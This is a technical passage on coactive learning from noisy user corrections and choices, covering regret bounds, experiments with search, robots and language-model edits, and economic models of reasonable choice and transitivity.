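However, no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this with a problem in which each round concerns a new feature that never comes up again. Each round has two possible answers, and whichever one the program gives, the other turns out to be better by 2/√T points. The user always returns the best answer, so α is 1 and there is no slack, but her corrections are useless for later rounds. The average regret is 2/√T, which equals the upper bound because R and ‖w*‖ are both 1 in this problem.

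### Slips that cancel and slack that persists

The first term of the bound is the average slack divided by α, so it shrinks over time only if the average slack does. The second term shrinks over time whatever the user does.

Suppose that whenever the program suggests B, the shopper returns A four times in five, gaining 1 point, but misreads a label and returns D one time in five, losing 2. On average she gains 0.4 of the 1 point available, so her feedback is α-informative in expectation, with α at 0.4 and no slack. If she also keeps A when the program suggests it, her slips do no lasting harm. The slack in a single round is −0.6 when she returns A and 2.4 when she returns D, which also averages to zero. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* did not allow negative slack, so in that paper slips cancel only in the version of the bound for expected feedback.

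Now suppose A is out of stock and the shopper overrates screens, so she accepts C when the program suggests it, even though B is worth 1 point more. She makes no improvement, so the slack equals α in every round. The first term of the bound is then α/α = 1 point, which is also the real regret. The numbers are the same for a shopper who knows B is better but doesn't bother to ask for it.

A tighter proof could not remove this floor. The absolute value of the inner product is at most the product of the lengths, so the average improvement tends to zero. Since α × average regret equals the average improvement plus the average slack, the average regret approaches the average slack divided by α.

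Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove a bound for losses that grow more than proportionally with regret. Only positive slack counts in this bound, so a good round can't offset a bad one, and the bound goes to zero only if the average of the positive parts does. Random mistakes within a round can still cancel out in the version for expected feedback.

They tested both kinds of error on simulated users, with a Yahoo web-search dataset and a million film ratings. In one experiment, the user sometimes returned one of five random options instead of a good correction, at a rate that still let her close half the gap on average. Regret went to zero, and after many rounds it was about the same as for a user who never erred. Such a user has to err less often as the suggestions improve, because less improvement is left to offset each error.

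In another experiment, regret settled above zero. The Yahoo data include a relevance label from 0 to 4 for each page, and the researchers defined true utility as the linear function of the page's features that best fits these labels. Their simulated user looked through the top ten results and moved the five with the highest labels to the top. Because no linear function fits the labels exactly, the user sometimes moved a page above one with higher true utility. Regret was slightly higher when the user looked through 25 results, probably because a longer list contains more pages whose labels are too high relative to their true utility.

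Errors can have this effect even if they aren't biased in one direction. When the program has already suggested the best ranking, any change the user makes is for the worse, and no improvement is possible to offset it. Part of the remaining regret may also come from how the experiment defined utility. The linear function only approximates the relevance judgments recorded in the labels, so some of the user's "mistakes" may have been improvements that the function couldn't represent.

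### Is a reasonable user's correction informative?

Reasonableness concerns how a user ranks the options in a set, while α-informativeness concerns how much she improves on one suggestion. A user can meet either condition without meeting the other.

The shopper from the first example picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so she is reasonable on that set. Suppose the program suggests A, shows her B and C as alternatives, and treats her pick as a correction. A is the best option, so the only informative response is to keep it. She does this half the time, and her pick is worth 2.3 points on average, compared with 3 for A. The slack is therefore 0.7 for any α.

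If she picks with the same probabilities whichever laptop the program suggests, her picks are worth 2.3 points on average. The average improvement of her picks over the Preference Perceptron's suggestions tends to zero, so the suggestions also end up worth 2.3 on average and the regret stays at 0.7. The program ends up suggesting A half the time, B three times in ten and C one time in five, which reproduces her mistakes. The Choice Perceptron gets the right ranking from the same picks because it compares each one with the average of the rejected options instead of with the option it ranks highest.

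For the opposite case, suppose the program suggests D, which has neither a good battery nor a good screen. A second shopper returns C 50% of the time, B 30% and A 20%. She isn't reasonable, because she returns the better of these three laptops less often. But each correction gains at least 1 of the 3 points available, so her feedback is strictly α-informative with α = 1/3. If she also always improves on B and C, her feedback has no slack and the Preference Perceptron's regret goes to zero.

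The second pattern is probably common among people who edit things, since small improvements take less work than large ones. A user who fixes spelling mistakes but leaves clumsy paragraphs alone is more likely to return a slightly better text than a much better one. She fails the test of reasonableness, but the program can still learn from her corrections.

Corrections also put more of the work on the user, who has to find the better option herself. Shivaswamy and Joachims measured how much this work helps by comparing the Preference Perceptron with a dueling bandit, an algorithm that picks both options itself and has the user choose the better one. The bandit changed its weights in a random direction and kept part of the change if the simulated user preferred the result. On web search, it needed about 28,000 rounds to match what the Preference Perceptron achieved in fewer than 100, even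 with the best of 25 settings chosen in hindsight. Random search is a weak baseline, though, and an algorithm that chose its comparisons carefully should narrow the gap.

### The web-search study

Few people rearrange search results, so a search engine has to infer the correction from clicks. To check whether this works, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 undergraduates who each answered the same 10 questions with Google. Five questions required finding information and five required finding a particular page. Students averaged 2.2 searches and 1.8 clicks per question.

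To infer the correction, the researchers took the results of the student's first search and moved every page the student had clicked to the top, including pages from later searches on the same question. Five other students ranked the pages by relevance. The researchers converted these rankings into scores from 0 to 5 and rated each list by adding up the scores of its top ten pages, giving more weight to higher positions.

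The inferred ranking was better than the original on about 60 per cent of queries and worse on about 10 per cent. The other 30 per cent were ties. In 88 per cent of those ties, the two rankings were identical because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. A program can detect and ignore these cases.

The rankings inferred from students' clicks were accurate even when the search results were poor. About a third of the students saw Google's results in the normal order, a third saw them with the top two swapped, and a third saw the top ten in reverse, and accuracy held up in all three groups. Poor results are harder to search through but easier to improve on, which is why the definition of α-informative feedback measures improvement relative to the gap between the results shown and the best possible results.

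The study shows that clicks usually favor better results, but the theorem requires more than that. The study doesn't estimate α or the slack, so it can't show how low the regret would get. The scores also came from other students' relevance judgments, so they wouldn't reveal any mistake that the searchers and assessors shared.

### Correcting a robot by hand

Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, used the Preference Perceptron to teach robots how to move objects, for example to keep a knife away from people or to carry eggs close to the table. It is hard to guide a robot arm with seven joints through a perfect movement, so it helps if the user only has to make a small improvement. The user could watch the robot's best-ranked movements on a screen and click one that was better than the top one. On the Baxter robot,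 she could also hold the wrist, which made the arm weightless, and push one point of the movement to a better place. On the PR2 robot, she dragged the point in a simulator instead.

These corrections came from seven people. Five students trained Baxter on supermarket checkout tasks and two trained the PR2 on household tasks, with ten tasks each. They stopped when they were satisfied with the robot's top choice. Each task took about three clicks and two corrections of the arm, and about 5.5 minutes on Baxter. The Baxter users rated the movements they had taught between 3.0 and 4.4 out of 5 on average. This is weak evidence that the movements were good, because there were few users and they decided when to stop and rated their own results. But the study does show that people can give this kind of feedback quickly.

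Jain and colleagues also tested a program that treats each correction as the best possible movement. Experts rated 3,400 movements from 1 to 5, and the researchers scored each program's top choice by its rating as a fraction of the best available rating. Over the first 20 rounds of feedback, the Preference Perceptron averaged 0.89 on checkout tasks and 0.85 on household tasks. The program that treated corrections as optimal averaged 0.45 and 0.54. On checkout tasks, it did worse than a set of hand-written rules (0.57). The corrections it received contradicted one another, because a movement treated as the best in one round became the one to improve in the next.

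### When the program lacks the right features

The program can't learn from a correction if it has no feature for what the user changed. Suppose the shopper swaps the suggested laptop for one that is identical but lighter, and the program doesn't record weight. The two laptops have the same feature list, so the program learns nothing and makes the same mistake next time.

*Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) lets the user explain some of her corrections, for example by saying that she prefers indoor activities in winter. The program adds her reason as a new feature with an initial weight of zero and learns the weight from later corrections. It asks for a reason only when no set of weights on its current features could account for all the corrections so far. Noise in the user's corrections can also cause this, so in principle the program might ask in every round, although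 this didn't happen in the experiments.

Missing features add a second error term to the regret bound:

average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) × Σ(ξ + η) + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T)

Here η is the part of the user's improvement that comes from features the program doesn't have. If the lighter laptop is worth 1 point more to the shopper, η is 1. A missing feature can therefore keep the bound from ever falling below a certain level, even if the user never makes a mistake.

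Teso and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated users per task. Each user made the smallest change that seemed like an improvement, judging with slightly wrong weights. In an artificial task with 50 features, the program that asked for reasons started with 2 features and brought the median user's loss to zero after 41 rounds, having asked for about 30 features. Ordinary coactive learning reached zero loss in 11 rounds when it had all 50 features from the start, but never did so with 80 per cent of them or fewer. In a harder trip-planning task, the program that asked for reasons did about as well from round 50 onwards as one that started with 60 per cent of the features.

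Real users may find it hard to give the most important reason, which the simulated users usually gave. A correction may also mean that the user has changed her mind, and *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that programs distinguish local corrections from changes in goals or preferences.

### Language models that learn from edits

People who use a language model to draft an email or a report often edit the draft before they send it. Each edit is a correction in the coactive sense, and it requires no extra effort from the user. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to this case, where utility is no longer a simple weighted sum of features.

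Tucker and colleagues' bound keeps the slack term and replaces the second term with the accumulated loss of whatever method learns from the pairs of drafts and edits. Regret goes to zero if there is no lasting slack and this loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The proof above guarantees that slow growth for the Preference Perceptron, but nobody has such a guarantee for a large neural network, and they don't expect a comparable formula. The theorem therefore shows what a good learning method must achieve, but not that any method for language models achieves it. Tucker and colleagues' method assumes the Bradley–Terry model and trains the language model to make the edited text more probable and the draft less probable.

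In the experiments, the researchers simulated all the edits using a second language model, the expert, in place of the user. They defined true utility by the expert's preferences. In one version, the expert wrote several complete responses and returned the one that improved on the draft the least. In another, it rewrote only the last few tokens (words or parts of words) of the draft. The learner improved in both versions, even when the expert changed only the last five tokens of a summary.

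The researchers then let the expert make mistakes. If none of its responses beat the draft, it returned the best of them anyway. This happened more often as the learner improved, until over 35 per cent of the corrections were wrong for a model with 7 billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts, and over 45 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter assistant. The learners still improved. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with those of the original models, and preferred the trained models' responses this often:

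| Feedback used in training | Summaries | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections, all of them improvements | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| Corrections, some of them wrong | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| Choices between two of the model's own drafts, never wrong | 56.0% | 54.4% |

The wrong corrections probably did little harm. The expert returned the best text it had, so the loss in utility was often small, and the bound depends on the size of the errors, not their number. The expert also had no lasting bias relative to the true utility, because its own preferences defined that utility. But a person who wrongly cuts the caveats from every draft would add slack that doesn't average out. The comparison with choices favors corrections too, because only the corrections contained text by the expert whose preferences set the standard.

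*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) continues the theory by analysing several algorithms for learning from edits. Its subtitle lists preference, supervision and reward, and the first two make different assumptions about the user. If an edit is treated as a preference, the new text only has to be better than the draft, as in coactive learning. Under supervision, the program imitates the new text on the assumption that it is the right answer, and that assumption failed for the robots.

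Real people's edits may also differ from simulated ones. *LangMark* (2025), a collection of machine translations that human linguists corrected, found that even the language models that edited the most made fewer changes than the linguists. A model simulating a human editor may therefore leave alone things that a person would fix.

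## How does the assumption compare with other models of noisy choice?

Stronger assumptions about a user's errors let a learner infer more from her choices, as long as the assumptions are true. The table orders the main assumptions from strongest to weakest, for a choice between two options whose true utilities differ by d.

| Assumption | Chance that the user picks the better option |
|---|---|
| Perfect choice | 1 |
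| Bradley–Terry model with known λ | 1 / (1 + exp(−λd)) |
| Unknown curve | F(d), where F is the same for every pair and rises from one half as d grows |
| Reasonableness | at least one half for every pair |
| Better than random | the same for pairs, but weaker than reasonableness for larger sets |

Starting with the Bradley–Terry model, each assumption implies the one below it. Perfect choice does not imply the Bradley–Terry model, because the model's formula leaves some chance of error at every λ, but a perfect chooser still satisfies the last two assumptions.

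The reverse implications don't hold. Laptop A is worth 1 point more than B, and B is worth 1 point more than C, so any single curve F gives the shopper the same error rate on both pairs. But A is B with a better screen, while choosing between B and C means trading battery against screen. She might well pick A over B 95 per cent of the time and B over C only 60 per cent. She is reasonable on both pairs, but no curve F fits both rates.

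### Manski's rank order property

Economists had the condition about forty years before Dragone and colleagues named it. It goes back to Manski (1975), whose *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice* uses the familiar model in which a person picks the option with the largest total of utility and random error. The errors needn't follow a bell curve, but they are independent and come from the same distribution for every option in the set. In *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, Komarova (2026) states that, under these assumptions, one option is at least as likely to be chosen as another if and only if its utility is at least as high. Komarova calls this Manski's rank order property, and its formula is the same as the definition of a reasonable user. Manski derived the property from an assumption about errors, whereas Dragone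 and colleagues assume it directly.

In Manski's model, the error distribution may change from one set of options to the next, as long as it is symmetric across the options within each set. The model therefore allows for the shopper who finds it harder to choose between B and C than between A and B. According to *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in conditional moment inequalities for discrete choice* (2015), economists have used the property for this reason when they don't know how the size of the errors depends on the options.

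The word "utility" has a slightly different meaning here. An economist who studies how commuters travel usually sees one choice from each of many people, so the choice probabilities are shares of a population. The utility in the formula is the part that the recorded features explain, and the "error" includes everything else. If a commuter takes the slow bus because her friend drives it, that reason is part of the error, even though she has made no mistake. In preference elicitation, the same formula describes one person's choices, and u* is meant to reflect everything that matters to her. Evidence that a population satisfies the rank order property therefore doesn't show that its members are reasonable users.

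### Which errors preserve the order?

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) prove in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the errors need only be interchangeable, not independent. Interchangeable means that relabelling the options leaves the errors' joint distribution unchanged. The errors can therefore be correlated, as when a tired shopper undervalues every option.

If the errors are interchangeable, swapping the utilities of two options swaps their choice probabilities, so two options with equal utilities are equally likely to be chosen. Raising the utility of one raises its probability and lowers the other's, so the better option is more likely to be chosen.

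A model of "utility plus random error" has to restrict the errors, because it can reproduce any choice probabilities if the modeller is free to pick the error distribution. Goeree and colleagues cite this result from Haile and co-authors. Requiring the errors to average zero isn't enough, even for two options. Suppose the shopper judges laptop A accurately at 3 points, but overrates B by 2 points nine times in ten and underrates it by 18 points the tenth time. Her error about B averages zero, yet B looks better to her 90 per cent of the time. For a pair, the median of the difference between the two errors matters instead. If it is zero, she picks the better option at least half the time.

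In the earlier example of the unknown brand, bell-shaped errors of different sizes made the worst of three laptops the most likely pick. Such errors can also make a user's choices worse on average than random ones. Suppose the shopper judges A accurately, but her error about B has a standard deviation of 10 points and her error about C has one of 20. She will pick A 29 per cent of the time, B 31 per cent and C 40 per cent. Her average pick is worth 1.89 points, less than the 2 points of a random pick, so the Choice Perceptron's estimate would on average move away from her true weights. Goeree and colleagues construct a similar example, although the variances they state are too small to produce the probabilities they report (larger ones do). They knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

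Bell-shaped errors with unequal spreads don't cause this problem when the user chooses between two options, because the difference between two independent errors of this kind is still symmetric around zero. In this respect, the "reasonable user" assumption is safer when the program shows two options than when it shows five.

Komarova finds that the order also holds when users are careless in some other ways. For example, a user might identify the option that seems best, given her random errors, but pick it only 60 per cent of the time and otherwise pick one of the others at random. She is still never more likely to choose a worse option than a better one. The same holds if she makes a shortlist of the seemingly best option and some random others, then picks from it at random.

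Limited attention is more damaging. Suppose the shop displays C by the entrance, and on 40 per cent of visits the shopper buys it without noticing B. On the other visits she compares the two and picks B 73 per cent of the time. Overall she picks C 56 per cent of the time, although B is better. A learner could still recover the right order if it were given the rate at which she overlooks B. If the laptops were equally good, she would pick C on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70 per cent of visits, so 56 per cent implies that B is better. The learner needs only the difference between the chance that she sees C alone and the chance that she sees B alone.

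This correction doesn't extend easily to larger sets. Komarova shows that a simple threshold between two options works only if the attention probabilities satisfy certain balance conditions, which become more restrictive as the number of options grows. When these conditions fail, the same choice probabilities can come from opposite rankings. The learner would then need to know the distribution of the errors as well as the attention probabilities.

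### Regular quantal response

Goeree and colleagues arrived at the condition from game theory. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player tends to choose actions with higher expected payoffs but makes mistakes, and takes account of the other players' mistakes. Applied work mostly used the logistic formula for these mistakes. Goeree and colleagues replaced it with four axioms:

- **Interiority:** every action has some chance of being chosen.
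- **Continuity:** the chances change smoothly as payoffs change.
- **Responsiveness:** raising an action's payoff raises its chance.
- **Monotonicity:** an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower payoff.

Monotonicity corresponds to reasonableness. Together with continuity, it implies that equally good actions are equally likely to be chosen, which gives the exact formula in Dragone and colleagues' definition. The other axioms require more than reasonableness does. For instance, a reasonable user may become less likely to pick A when A improves, as long as A's rank by probability still matches its rank by quality.

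Monotonicity is a weak axiom, but it can still rule out many outcomes. Goeree and colleagues apply it to a version of matching pennies in which Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Row wins if the choices are Up and Left or Down and Right, and Column wins otherwise. The winner gets 1, except that Row gets 9 for Up and Left. Row does better on average with Up if Column plays Left more than one time in six, and Column does better with Left if Row plays Up less than half the time. If both players satisfy monotonicity, Row must play Up at least half the time and Column must play Left between one sixth and one half of the time. Only one sixth of all possible combinations meet these conditions, so an experiment could easily contradict the axiom.

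The axioms also cover people whose choices no curve F describes. Goeree and colleagues point out that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They model this with a power law, in which choice probabilities depend on the ratios of utilities instead of their differences. In its simplest form, each option's probability is its share of the total utility. For the laptops this gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. These are close to the shopper's actual probabilities, as were those from the Plackett–Luce formula with λ = 0.5.

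The two formulas give very different predictions for three laptops worth 13, 12 and 11 points. Plackett–Luce predicts the same probabilities as for the original three, 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, while the power law predicts 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. A learner that had fitted either formula to the original laptops could be badly wrong about these. The reasonable user assumption predicts only the order of the probabilities, which is the same under both formulas.

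### What does assuming less cost?

The main drawback is that the learner can't infer from reasonableness alone how strongly the user prefers one option to another. Suppose the shopper picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and a fifth laptop, E, over B 99 per cent of the time. E's lead over B is 4.6 times as large as A's under a logistic curve, and 3.8 times as large under the Thurstone model's normal curve. Reasonableness implies only that A and E are both better than B. It doesn't imply that E is better than A, because a reasonable user may make more mistakes when the difference is larger.

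We can see the drawback in the shopper's weights, which are 2 for a good battery and 1 for a good screen. Suppose the learner can query her any number of times about every pair of the laptops A, B, C and D, and that, except in the last row, her choices really follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| What the learner assumes | What it can work out |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model with known λ | a battery is worth 2 and a screen 1 |
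| Unknown curve | a battery is worth twice as much as a screen |
| Reasonableness | a battery is worth more than a screen, and both are worth something |
| Perfect choice, by a shopper who never errs | the same as under reasonableness |

The learner that doesn't know the curve infers the ratio by comparing error rates. The shopper picks B over C exactly as often as C over D, and the same curve applies to both pairs, so the two differences in utility must be equal. B and C differ by a battery minus a screen, and C and D differ by a screen, so a battery must be worth two screens. The learner gets an exact ratio only because the differences are equal. If a battery were worth 2.5 points, the shopper would pick B over C more reliably than C over D, and the learner could conclude only that a battery is worth more than two screens.

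A learner that assumes the wrong error curve can get a precise but wrong answer. If the shopper's errors followed a normal curve and the learner assumed a logistic one, the learner could estimate from her choices against D that a battery is worth 2.25 screens. The error is small for most purposes, and the estimate is much better than knowing only that the number is above 1.

Reasonableness can also recover the ratio if the options vary finely enough. Suppose the shop can offer screens of any quality. The learner asks the shopper to choose between a good battery with no screen feature and a short battery life with a good screen, and improves the screen until the shopper picks each option half the time. This happens at a screen quality of 2, which gives the ratio without any curve. The scale of the weights remains unknown, but it doesn't affect the order.

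### Manski's estimator and its speed

Manski also proposed the maximum score estimator, a way of estimating the weights that relies only on the order. In its simplest form, a set of weights gets one point for each rejected option it ranks below the chosen one, and the estimator selects the weights with the most points. If the shopper makes 100 choices from A, B and C, and picks them 50, 30 and 20 times, weights that rank A above B above C score 2 × 50 + 1 × 30 = 130. Weights that rank A above C above B score 120, and every other order scores less.

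The maximum score estimator converges more slowly than a correctly specified logistic model. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices, while the logistic model's shrinks with the square root. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as many choices with maximum score and 100 times as many with the logistic model.

A rough calculation shows where the cube root comes from. Suppose the learner has n choices between pairs with finely varying features, and must distinguish the true weights from weights that differ by a small amount δ.

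1. The two sets of weights disagree only about pairs that are nearly tied, which are a fraction of about δ of all pairs, or nδ choices.
2. On those pairs the user is close to tossing a coin. She favours the better option by a margin of only about δ, so the true weights score about nδ × δ = nδ² more points on average.
3. Chance alone moves the score on nδ choices by about √(nδ).
4. The true weights stand out only if nδ² is larger than √(nδ), which means that δ must be larger than about 1/∛n.

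A logistic model does better than maximum score because it also uses information from choices that are far from tied. If the shopper picks an option 88 per cent of the time instead of 95, the logistic model estimates a smaller difference in value between the options, while maximum score identifies only which one she prefers.

The slow rate matters less if the aim is to recommend products. Weights that are off by 0.1 misrank about one pair in ten, and the options in those pairs differ in value by only about 0.1, so the average loss across all pairs is about 0.01. The 1/√T bound for the Choice Perceptron also concerns the value of the program's suggestions, so it measures something different from the slow rate.

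Rankings let the maximum score estimator work under weaker assumptions than single choices do. *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) extends the estimator to people who rank several options. It still converges at the cube-root rate, but if people rank the whole set, it tolerates errors that are larger for some options than for others. When people only pick a favourite, such errors can reverse the order of the options. Full rankings probably help because they compare every pair of options, and pairwise comparisons are less sensitive to these errors.

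Exact ties cause a different problem. Suppose a second shopper values a battery and a screen equally, so she picks B over C exactly half the time. Knowing that exact probability would determine the ratio of her weights, but in any finite number of choices she will usually have picked one laptop slightly more often. The maximum score estimate then gives one feature more weight than the other, and which one it favors can keep changing however much data is added. *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov, 2026) proves that this happens for a broad class of such estimators when all features are discrete, like the yes-or-no features of the laptops. With continuous features, exact ties are too rare to matter.

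The proposed remedy is to repeat the estimation on many smaller random samples of the data and keep only the weights that the estimator selects in more than a chosen share of the samples, where that share must be above half. In the example, about half the samples favour the battery and half the screen, so only equal weights, which lie on the border of both regions, are kept.

### When is the order enough?

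Whether the missing strength matters depends on the learner's task. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, separate two tasks for linear utilities: predicting which of two new options a user would prefer, and recovering her weights. If the learner doesn't choose the comparisons, it can efficiently learn to predict under suitable conditions, even from noisy answers, as long as answers that are nearly coin tosses aren't too common. For many distributions of such comparisons, it can't recover the weights without strong further assumptions, even if the user makes no mistakes. If the learner can choose its own questions, it can do both. The learner in the screens example chose its questions, finding the ratio by adjusting the quality until the shopper was undecided.

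The same distinction appears in work on reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a language model's answers. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, which means ranking answers in the same order as their true utility. The Bradley–Terry model has this property, but so do alternatives, including the ordinary classifier they propose, which predicts whether an answer will win its comparison.

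Ranking answers in the right order is enough for a system that writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score, but not for one that maximises the average score. Suppose one version of an assistant always writes answers worth 2 points, and another writes answers worth 3 points half the time and 0 points the other half. The first is better on average, by 2 points to 1.5. A reward model that gave the 3-point answers a score of 10 and scored the rest correctly would still rank all the answers in the right order, but it would put the second version ahead by 5 to 2.

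### When do errors reveal more than perfect choices?

The table shows that the learner can work out less from the perfect chooser than from the noisy shopper. The perfect chooser always picks B over C and C over D, so repeating the questions adds nothing. The noisy shopper's error rates show how far apart the laptops are in value to her, provided that the learner knows how the error rate depends on that difference, or at least that the same curve relates the two for every pair.

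Another kind of noise has no such benefit. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, assume that the user's error rate depends only on which option is truly best, and not on how much better it is. In the constant noise model, for example, a shopper might be wrong 10 per cent of the time on every pair. Her answers reveal the order of her preferences but not their strength, so her errors only reduce what can be learned. A perfect answer to a well-chosen question about two options gives 1 bit of information, and hers gives 0.53.

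The learner in this model has to know the error rates, but they needn't be low. If a shopper picks the worse option 90 per cent of the time, the learner can reverse her answers, so each one gives it the same 0.53 bits as an answer from a shopper who errs 10 per cent of the time. The first shopper is far from reasonable, and the Choice Perceptron, which doesn't use error rates, would learn the opposite of what she wants.

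#### Decisions under uncertainty

People also make mistakes because they lack information, and these mistakes can be especially revealing about their preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the weight she gives to the mistake of treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the weight she gives to the mistake of not treating someone who is. The learner's task is to infer c, which expresses her preference between the two mistakes.

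If the patient is having a heart attack with probability q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c). Treating is better when q is greater than c. A doctor who treats patients with a 12 per cent risk but not those with an 8 per cent risk therefore has a c between 0.08 and 0.12. If test results always showed for certain whether a patient was having a heart attack, q would be 0 or 1, every sensible doctor would make the same decisions, and the learner could never find c. Uncertain cases serve the same purpose here as the finely varying screens did for the shopper.

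For a doctor who always makes the best decision given what she knows, Laidlaw and Russell prove that the learner can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, from

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to get within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If such borderline cases are ten times rarer, the learner needs 738. Making the error ten times smaller takes only ten times as many decisions, because the doctor's choices switch cleanly at the threshold.

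The result also covers some doctors who decide badly. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate and ignores the electrocardiogram. She will always make the wrong decision about some patients, so she isn't a reasonable user when judged against the full record. If the learner knows which data she uses, it can recalculate each patient's risk from those data alone and find c from the same number of decisions as before. If it knows only that she uses some subset of the data, it can still find c under an extra smoothness condition, but the bound on the number of decisions grows with 1/ε².

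In all these cases, the learner needs the probability of a heart attack for each combination of symptoms. Laidlaw and Russell admit that this is rarely known in practice, although statisticians have methods for estimating it. The learner also needs a list of the ways the doctor might be going wrong, and the list must include the right one. Finally, the doctor has to minimise expected loss within her limits, which people don't always do.

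#### Known biases

In *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) extend the point to people who plan irrationally over several steps. They simulated various systematic biases and found that a biased person can reveal more about her goals than a perfectly rational one, if the learner has the correct model of her bias. A learner that wrongly treated the bias as random noise did much worse, sometimes worse than if it had ignored her behaviour.

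The laptops show how both can happen. Suppose the learner already knows that a battery is worth more to the shopper than a screen, but not how much more. It can then predict that a perfect chooser would always pick B over C. A shopper who overrates screens by half picks B only if a battery is worth more than 1.5 screens, so either choice tells the learner something new. But the learner has to know the size of the bias. If a battery is really worth 1.2 screens, she will pick C every time, and a learner that assumes she is reasonable will conclude that she would be better off with C.

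## Do people's choices behave this way?

We cannot observe a person's true utility, so we cannot check directly whether she is a reasonable user. But if her true utility stays fixed, the definition has consequences that we can test from her choices alone.

Suppose a traveller picks hotel A more often than hotel B from one list on a booking site. If she is reasonable, A is worth more to her than B, so she can't pick B more often than A from any other list that contains both.

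For pairs, her majority choices also have to fit together. If she usually picks A over B and usually picks B over C, then A is worth more than B and B more than C, so she must pick A over C at least half the time. Psychologists call this condition weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(A over B) ≥ ½ and P(B over C) ≥ ½, then P(A over C) ≥ ½

If a user passes this test for every three options, we can rank the options by her majority choices and assign utilities in that order, so she is reasonable on pairs for some utility function. But people can be consistent and still mistaken, so these utilities may not be her true ones, and the test can refute the assumption but not confirm it.

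### Choices that go round in a circle

The psychologist Amos Tversky looked for violations in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), using five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The chances of winning barely differ between neighbouring gambles, so a person might ignore the difference and take the larger prize. She would then choose d over e, c over d, b over c and a over b. But the chances in a and e differ too much to ignore, so she would choose e over a.

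Tversky tried the gambles on 18 students and kept the eight whose first answers tended towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair. He mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers hard to remember, and at the end of each session the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

One participant picked a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent. If those percentages are accurate, this person is not reasonable under any utility function.

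If true utility is the average winnings, the participant usually picked the worse gamble in seven of the ten pairs, but usually picked the better one in the other three, which include the pair with the most at stake. By the gain formula for pairs, a Choice Perceptron that showed every pair equally often would lose about 0.6 cents of utility per round, so the little it learned from these answers would be wrong.

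Tversky concluded that five of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity by more than chance could explain. He also pointed out that inconsistency alone can't produce a true violation. Noise can make a user's choices less reliable, but it can't make her majority choices circular.

In a small sample, however, choices can appear to violate transitivity by chance. Someone who is indifferent between two gambles will pick a particular one at least 12 times out of 20 about a quarter of the time. Iverson and Falmagne (1985) showed that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution to allow for this, and after their correction only one participant's violation was significant. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) used more accurate methods in *Violations of transitive preference* and found significant violations for three participants.

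### Intransitive preferences or changing ones?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that even a significant violation of transitivity wouldn't show that a person has intransitive preferences, because her preferences may change between choices.

Their example is a student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her two places each time. Over many meetings, she picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B) two times in three, the library over the coffee shop (C) two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two times in three. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, so she ranks them A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Her ranking is transitive each day, but her majority choices over all the meetings form a cycle.

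Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings. For up to five options, this is possible exactly when every three of them satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser just passes, since ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. Another student's adviser, whose choices look more orderly, fails.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
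|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | fails | passes |
| Second adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | passes | fails |

The reasonable user assumption requires weak stochastic transitivity, so the second adviser could be a reasonable user but the first could not. However, Dragone and colleagues' definition lets utility depend on the context, so the first adviser counts as a user who never makes a mistake if the program records the day of the week. Otherwise, no fixed utility function describes her choices.

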